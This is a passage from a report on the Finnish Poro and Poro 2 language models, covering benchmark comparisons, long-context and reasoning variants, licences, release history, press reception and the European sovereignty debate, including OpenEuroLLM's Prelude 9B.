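| Finnish IFEval | 47.3 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
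| Finnish MT-Bench (1–10) | 4.10 | 6.75 | 7.06 | 7.40 | 7.77 |
| Finnish AlpacaEval 2 | 2.1 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 25.7 | 42.0 |
| English IFEval | 79.5 | 79.3 | 86.7 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| English MT-Bench (1–10) | 7.70 | 7.33 | 8.33 | 8.35 | 8.41 |
| English AlpacaEval 2 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 49.8 |

In head-to-head comparisons on the Finnish MT-Bench, Poro 2 8B had an adjusted win rate of 85% against Llama 3.1 8B, and Poro 2 70B had 66% against Llama 3.3 70B, the model that generated its training answers. Zosa and colleagues also report that Poro 2 8B tied with Llama 3.3 70B in these comparisons, at 51%. But when the judge rated answers one at a time, Poro 2 8B scored 6.75 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 7.40. Poro 2 8B was also five points behind on IFEval.

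GPT-4o judged the answers on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a strong reference model. Answers in the wrong language got the lowest mark on the Finnish MT-Bench and automatically lost on AlpacaEval. Part of the 8B model's large lead may therefore come from answering in Finnish more reliably, rather than from giving better answers. On IFEval, which needs no judge, Poro 2 70B was slightly behind Llama 3.3 in Finnish and more than four points behind in English. Preference tuning had lowered its English score by 3.5 points.

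Poro 2 is also still weaker in Finnish than in English on demanding tasks. AMD Silo AI reports that the 70B model scored 6.10 for reasoning and 6.70 for mathematics on the Finnish MT-Bench, compared with 8.15 and 8.20 in English. Poro 34B Chat scored far lower in Finnish in both categories, so the progress is large even if the team did not test the two models in exactly the same way.

### Comparisons with other open models

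AMD compared Poro 2 only with Llama, so its results don't show whether a Finnish user would do better with a different model. Kytöniemi and colleagues tested Poro 2 70B against Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. TurkuNLP helped build Poro, so any bias in the tests should have favoured it. Gemma was the strongest overall on multiple-choice tasks, with less than half as many parameters as Poro 2. Poro 2 and Scout came next, and Poro 34B Chat was behind all three on most tasks.

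Poro 2's scores depended heavily on question format. They were often very good when the test measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, but erratic when the prompt listed the options. On SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a Finnish text, Poro 2 led with 0.31, against 0.29 for Gemma and 0.25 for Scout. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised both rivals' scores to about 0.59 but lowered Poro 2's to 0.16. The rivals could apparently find the answers without the example but needed it to give them in the expected form.

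A test by researchers not involved in Poro is less favourable. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked open models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 breast cancer screening and treatment patients.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1% |
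| Poro 2 70B | 90.6% (955 questions) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% |
| Poro 2 8B | 70.2% (955 questions) |

The Poro models answered only 955 of the questions because many records exceeded their context window of about 8,000 tokens. Poro 2 70B also trailed Llama 3.1 70B on the shortest quarter of the records, with 92.6% against 96.4%, so the context limit doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3 4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a small fraction of the parameters but did about as well on the full set as Poro 2 70B on its reduced one.

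The task mostly requires a model to find a fact and report it briefly, so writing good Finnish helps little. AMD also started from Llama's base version and did its own instruction tuning, so the loss may come from that tuning rather than the added Finnish. Still, neither test supports choosing Poro 2 70B over the best open models of 2025 for reading Finnish documents. Neither test measured the quality of written Finnish, where AMD reports Poro's clearest lead.

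### Poro 2 Long and reasoning in Finnish

Llama 3.1 can process 128,000 tokens at once, but Poro 2 lost this ability because its continued pretraining used passages of about 8,000 tokens. In July 2026 Hakala and colleagues described how they restored it in the 8B model. Llama encodes each token's position as a set of rotation angles, and text longer than the training passages produces angles the model has not learned to use. They used LongRoPE, which rescales the angles to fit longer texts and searches for a separate scaling factor for each of the 64 angles. LumiOpen's data sheet, *Poro 2 Long Base Model*, lists factors from about 1.07 to 17.

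The model then trained on 4B tokens, about 2% of the amount used to add Finnish. English and Finnish documents each made up 40% of the data, and code and mathematics 10% each. Short-text scores hardly changed. On OneRuler, a test of finding information in long texts, the new base model scored 51.4 in Finnish at 128,000 tokens, compared with 40.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. In English at the same length, it scored 56.6, compared with 63.1 for Llama.

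Instruction tuning then undid much of the gain. On HELMET, an English test of long documents, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 49.0 to 27.8. The team then averaged the tuned and untuned models' parameters, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which raised the score to 43.0. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 56.5. Even in Finnish, the Llama model scored higher at 32,000 tokens, 67.5 to 46.6, though the two were level at 128,000.

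Poro 2 Long Instruct is also weaker than Llama in English conversation, scoring 6.84 against Llama's 7.70 on MT-Bench. In Finnish it scored 6.18, above Llama's 4.10 but below the older Poro 2 8B Instruct's 6.75. For short conversations in either language, the older model is the better choice.

Hakala and colleagues also made a separate version that reasons about mathematics in Finnish. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and most open ones do so in English or Chinese whatever the user's language. The team first trained the model on 2.2 million worked solutions in English and 1.4 million that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, had translated into Finnish. In smaller trials, adding English solutions did little for Finnish, unlike in continued pretraining. When the team kept 400,000 Finnish solutions and raised the number of English ones from 400,000 to 1.6 million, scores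 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 41.0% to 49.5% in English but only from 31.5% to 33.3% in Finnish.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem eight times, a program checked the answers, and training made the more successful attempts more likely. The team kept only problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of trial attempts, since it learns little from those it always or never solves. Training with separate English and Finnish problem sets worked better than training with a combined set, because the same problems were not equally hard in both languages.

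| Mathematics score (%) | AIME 2025 English | AIME 2025 Finnish | AIME 2026 English | AIME 2026 Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 2 after supervised tuning | 49.9 | 40.3 | 60.4 | 47.8 |
| Poro 2 after reinforcement learning | 60.7 | 52.1 | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.6 | 5.1 | 38.9 | 2.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 29.9 | 7.4 | 29.4 | 4.0 |

The models compared with Poro are weak in Finnish. Mistral does not list Finnish among Ministral's supported languages, and the DeepSeek model is an English-oriented version of Llama. Their scores show how much Finnish training adds, but not how Poro compares with the best open reasoning models. Hakala and colleagues left out Qwen3 30B, which they had used to check their translations and which solved 79% of a sample of problems in Finnish. They also picked the best saved copy of their own model by its results on the evaluation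 tests, which probably inflates its final scores a little.

Llama's tokenizer may explain part of the remaining gap between the languages. Finnish solutions take more tokens, and many hit the 32,000-token limit before reaching an answer. The Poro model consistently reasoned in the language of the question, while Ministral failed to reason in Finnish on 4% to 10% of the Finnish problems.

AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* (August 2026) presented the mathematics model as a preview that was not ready for production use. AMD expected to release Poro 3, a more capable reasoning model, later that year. As of early December 2026, Poro 3 does not appear to have come out.

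## Licences, public releases and reception in Europe

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

Silo AI and its partners released Poro 34B in stages, beginning about two months into its training, and followed it with Viking, a family of models for the Nordic languages. Poro 2 came out after AMD bought Silo AI. AMD Silo AI helps lead OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium that released its first model in December 2026.

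| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Training of Poro 34B begins |
| 12 November 2023 | First public release, at 30% of training, with checkpoints at 100B, 200B and 300B tokens |
| 30 November 2023 | Checkpoints at 400B and 500B tokens; plans for Nordic models |
| 20 February 2024 | Silo AI announces the end of training |
| April 2024 | Preprint on Poro 34B; first Viking checkpoints |
| 15 May 2024 | Finished version of Viking 7B |
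| 10 July 2024 | AMD agrees to buy Silo AI |
| 12 August 2024 | AMD completes the purchase |
| March to June 2025 | Poro 2 |
| 6 August 2026 | AMD announces Poro 2 Long |
| 3 December 2026 | OpenEuroLLM releases Prelude 9B |

Sources disagree about Poro 2's release date. The European Open Source AI Index gives March 2025. The hosting company Featherless AI dates the 70B instruct model to 27 May in its listing, *LumiOpen/Llama-Poro-2-70B-Instruct* (2025), and Zosa and colleagues published their account of the training on 18 June. AMD probably put the files online in May and announced them in June. The March date may be a mistake or refer to an earlier version.

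Silo AI released copies of Poro saved during training, under the name Poro Research Checkpoints, whereas most developers publish only the finished model. The copies were for researchers who could not afford to train a large model themselves. Each has its own branch in the model's online repository, and a user can load the 200B version, for instance, by changing one setting. Researchers can run the same test on every copy to see when the model gains an ability and whether it later loses it. They can also train an early copy further on different text to see what that text adds.

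However, checkpoints 100B tokens apart are too widely spaced for studying the earliest learning. The first already beat FinGPT on FIN-bench, so whatever put it ahead happened before that release. Silo AI's chief executive, Peter Sarlin, told VentureBeat that no other initiative had made training so transparent, but EleutherAI, a US research group, had published 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models in April 2023. Releasing checkpoints during training was less common.

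The Nordic model family first planned as "Poro 2" was to carry the Apache 2.0 licence, according to a November 2023 press release reprinted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. The version on Silo AI's own site describes the same models without using that name. The following April, Silo AI's *Viking 7B/13B/33B* (2024) introduced an "enhanced model family" from the same partners, covering all the Nordic languages, English and code. Viking therefore appears to be the planned Poro 2 under a new name. The models that AMD later called Poro 2 cover fewer languages and have a more restrictive licence.

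### How open the models are

Silo AI describes Poro 34B as "a fully open source model" in its model card. AMD calls the whole family open-source, but the label fits Poro 34B much better than Poro 2.

| | Poro 34B | Poro 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public |
| Training code | Public | Public |
| Pretraining data | All sources named, some hard to obtain | Added text from public collections; Meta's original data undisclosed |
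| Documentation | Model card and peer-reviewed paper | Model cards and blog posts |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 Community Licenses |

Poro 34B is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model free of charge, for any purpose. People who pass the model on must include the licence, keep copyright notices and mark the files they changed, but they may release their own version under other terms. The licence also covers any patents the makers hold on the model, though a user who sues someone by claiming that the model infringes a patent loses that protection. The permission is irrevocable, so no later owner of Silo AI can withdraw it.

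The licence applies to the model, not to the texts it was trained on. Because of copyright, Luukkonen and colleagues left out the two National Library of Finland collections, ePub and Lehdet, and removed Books3, a large set of mostly copyrighted books, from the English data. The remaining data still included copyrighted text, since web pages, forum comments and news articles generally belong to their writers or publishers.

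Outsiders can obtain much of the Finnish text, but they can't easily reproduce the exact 32B tokens. The paper links to 12 Finnish sources, one of which, the web collection mC4, is free to download. The Reddit link leads to the Finnish forum itself, and the Wikipedia link leads to the live encyclopedia, which has since changed. The Language Bank of Finland holds the Suomi24, STT and Yle archives and reserves many of its collections for academic users or people who apply for access. Anyone who gathered all 12 sources would still have to repeat TurkuNLP's cleaning. The phrase "data under open licenses" in the paper's abstract therefore overstates what the paper provides for Finnish.

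The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which keeps a widely used list of approved open-source licences, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, developers don't have to republish their training data if they describe all of it and state where others can get the parts that are available. Poro 34B comes close to meeting the definition.

Poro 2 builds on Llama 3.1, and nobody outside Meta knows what data that model was trained on. The training that the Poro team added is easier to reproduce than that of Poro 34B, because the Finnish text used in that stage came from a public collection and the team also published its instruction data. The index lists no preprint or peer-reviewed paper for Poro 2, and according to the index, the OSI does not recognise its licence.

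According to Featherless AI's *Llama Poro 2 8B base*, that model carries the Llama 3.1 licence. The 70B instruct model carries the Llama 3.3 licence, presumably because Llama 3.3 wrote most of its training answers. The main conditions are the same in both:

- Anyone who distributes the model, or a product that contains it, must include Meta's licence and display the words "Built with Llama".
- Anyone who distributes a new model trained with Llama or its output must begin the new model's name with "Llama". The full name of Poro 2's larger instruct model is therefore Llama-Poro-2-70B-Instruct.
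- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids military use, among other things.
- Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the Llama version need a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.
- Users lose their rights if they break the terms, or if they sue Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property.

Most Finnish companies and public bodies could easily meet Meta's licence conditions, though the defence forces might not. The Open Source Initiative rejects such licences because it does not accept limits on who may use a work or for what purpose. AMD states that it released the Poro 2 mathematics model under an open-source licence, but the model descends from Llama 3.1, so Meta's conditions should still apply to it.

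### Why the team considered open release safe

In their ethics statement, Luukkonen and colleagues acknowledged concerns about making powerful generative models widely available, but judged that the benefits of releasing Poro 34B clearly outweighed them. They argued mainly that a model of its size and training length was not at the frontier of capability, so releasing it introduced no new class of risk. They had also chosen heavily filtered texts, though they conceded that no filter is perfect. They warned against using the base model as it stands wherever it could significantly affect people's rights or well-being.

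The main argument is sound for catastrophic misuse, since Llama 33B was already in circulation and scored higher in English. But it does not cover Finnish, the one area in which Poro 34B was ahead of other open models. A model that handles Finnish well can help a fraudster whose own clumsy Finnish would give the scam away. FinGPT was already public and wrote fluent Finnish, so the added risk was probably small, but the paper reports no tests of misuse.

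### Press coverage and evidence of use

Early coverage was friendly and relied on Silo AI's own results. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported an independent test. VentureBeat suggested that Poro could give Europe a "homegrown alternative" to American systems, and called it the second major open language model from Europe after France's Mistral 7B. That count leaves out FinGPT, as well as BLOOM, which an international project trained in France in 2022. The Decoder's *Silo AI's Poro34B open-source LLM aims to master all official EU languages* grouped Poro with Mistral and a large investment in the German company Aleph Alpha, and concluded that Europe seemed to be "finally getting its act together".

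Yle, the broadcaster whose news archives are part of the training data, worked with SiloGen. Yle's chief executive, Merja Ylä-Anttila, said that models reflecting Finland's languages and culture were of the utmost importance to the broadcaster, according to Good News from Finland's *Finnish consortium unveils first member of planned family of European LLMs*. Her statement shows interest from a public body, but not that Yle uses Poro.

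Most of the documented use is in research. Other groups have tested the models on Finnish grammar and hospital records. Zosa and colleagues chose Poro 34B to translate their training data because of its earlier translation scores, and did not try other open systems. *EstLLM* (2026) describes an Estonian project that added Estonian to existing models and followed the Poro team's choice of data and method for preference tuning. Instruction and preference tuning together took 266 GPU-hours on LUMI, or a little over eight hours on 32 GPUs. Researchers in a small country can manage that much computing, although the continued pretraining before it takes far more.

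There is little evidence of commercial use. Featherless AI offers Poro 2 models to its customers, and a user of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has posted a copy of the 8B instruct model. Neither shows how many people run the models. Silo AI named Allianz, Happeo, Sandvik and Tietoevry as SiloGen clients in 2023 but did not say whether any of them used Poro.

### The promise of European sovereignty

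With its first release, Silo AI announced a family of models for all official European languages. In February 2024 it said that the remaining EU languages would come after the Nordic ones, and that May, TNW's *Silo AI has built a Nordic LLM family* (2024) reported that the company planned to add all of them by the end of the year. Poro and Viking together cover Danish, English, Finnish and Swedish, which are four of the EU's 24 official languages, as well as Norwegian and Icelandic, which are not official EU languages.

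Silo AI presented the project as a contribution to "digital sovereignty". Sarlin told VentureBeat that Europe needed models that capture its values, culture and languages, and that the value companies create with them should stay in Europe. The cultural claim was always doubtful for Poro 34B, which was trained mostly on English web text and code, and the economic claim became harder to maintain when an American company bought Silo AI.

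AMD agreed to buy Silo AI for about $665 million (€614 million) in cash. Sarlin stayed on as head of the team and called the sale a way to increase its impact. TNW's *US chip giant AMD to buy European LLM leader Silo AI* (2024) noted that Sarlin had described multilingual models as part of Europe's digital infrastructure, and that Silo AI's models would now be part of a US company. Techzine's *AMD targets Europe with acquisition of Silo AI for 665 million* was more hopeful, arguing that Europe could develop AI in its own way even if it needed help from a company like AMD.

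The sale did not affect anyone's right to use Poro 34B, but it gave a foreign owner control over later models. Finland continued to support the team through Business Finland, its innovation funding agency, which awarded AMD Silo AI money for a programme that also gives the participating organisations access to LUMI. Sarlin estimated the programme's overall effect on research and development at around €100 million over five years.

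AMD argues that openness matters more for digital sovereignty than ownership does. Its *Open Ecosystems* (2025) defines digital sovereignty as the ability to make independent technology choices, and recommends open standards and a variety of chips so that customers do not depend on one supplier. AMD, as Nvidia's smaller rival, stands to gain from this advice, but its record with Poro gives the argument some support. AMD presents Finnish as the demonstration language for a method that works for any language, and it has published instructions, code and some of the data. The Estonian project shows that others can build on such work without AMD's permission.

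Poro 2's reliance on Meta weakens AMD's case. *Open Ecosystems* also argues that no single entity should control any part of the AI stack, yet every Poro 2 model is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The makers of EuroLLM, a rival European project, chose to avoid such dependence. University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* warns that models from Meta and other large companies bring "limited openness and uncertain availability". Llama 3.1 will remain usable, but Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in 2025, deny companies based in the EU a licence to its multimodal models. The initial release consisted entirely of such models, so the Poro team could not simply repeat its method on them.

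### OpenEuroLLM and Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM has gone back to training from scratch. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Czechia coordinates the 20-partner consortium, and AMD Silo AI co-leads it. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (March 2026) announced plans for an 8B model by the summer, then a larger one, and new versions of Poro. Hajič warned that the project still did not have enough computing power for its final models.

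The first model came out on 3 December, as Cornelißen (2026) reported on the German site KIberblick. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes a base model trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its 36 target languages include every official EU language, the coverage Silo AI had promised three years earlier, though a much larger group built this model. The design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the consortium trained the parameters itself and could therefore choose the Apache 2.0 licence. It trained the model on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna with Nvidia chips.

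Prelude is also more open than either generation of Poro. The consortium has published its training code, logs, test results and most of its data, and is still preparing the data from the last phase. It saved a checkpoint about every 20B tokens, five times as often as the Poro team released them. OpenEuroLLM suggests using these checkpoints to study how a model acquires several languages.

For now Prelude is of little direct use to the public, since it cannot hold a conversation and has had no safety training. OpenEuroLLM expects to release an instruct version within weeks and has begun work on a 32B model. Covering so many languages also leaves less training text for each. About 80% of the text is English, mathematics and code, and an even split of the rest would give every other language about 57B tokens, less than half the amount of Finnish that Poro 34B processed.
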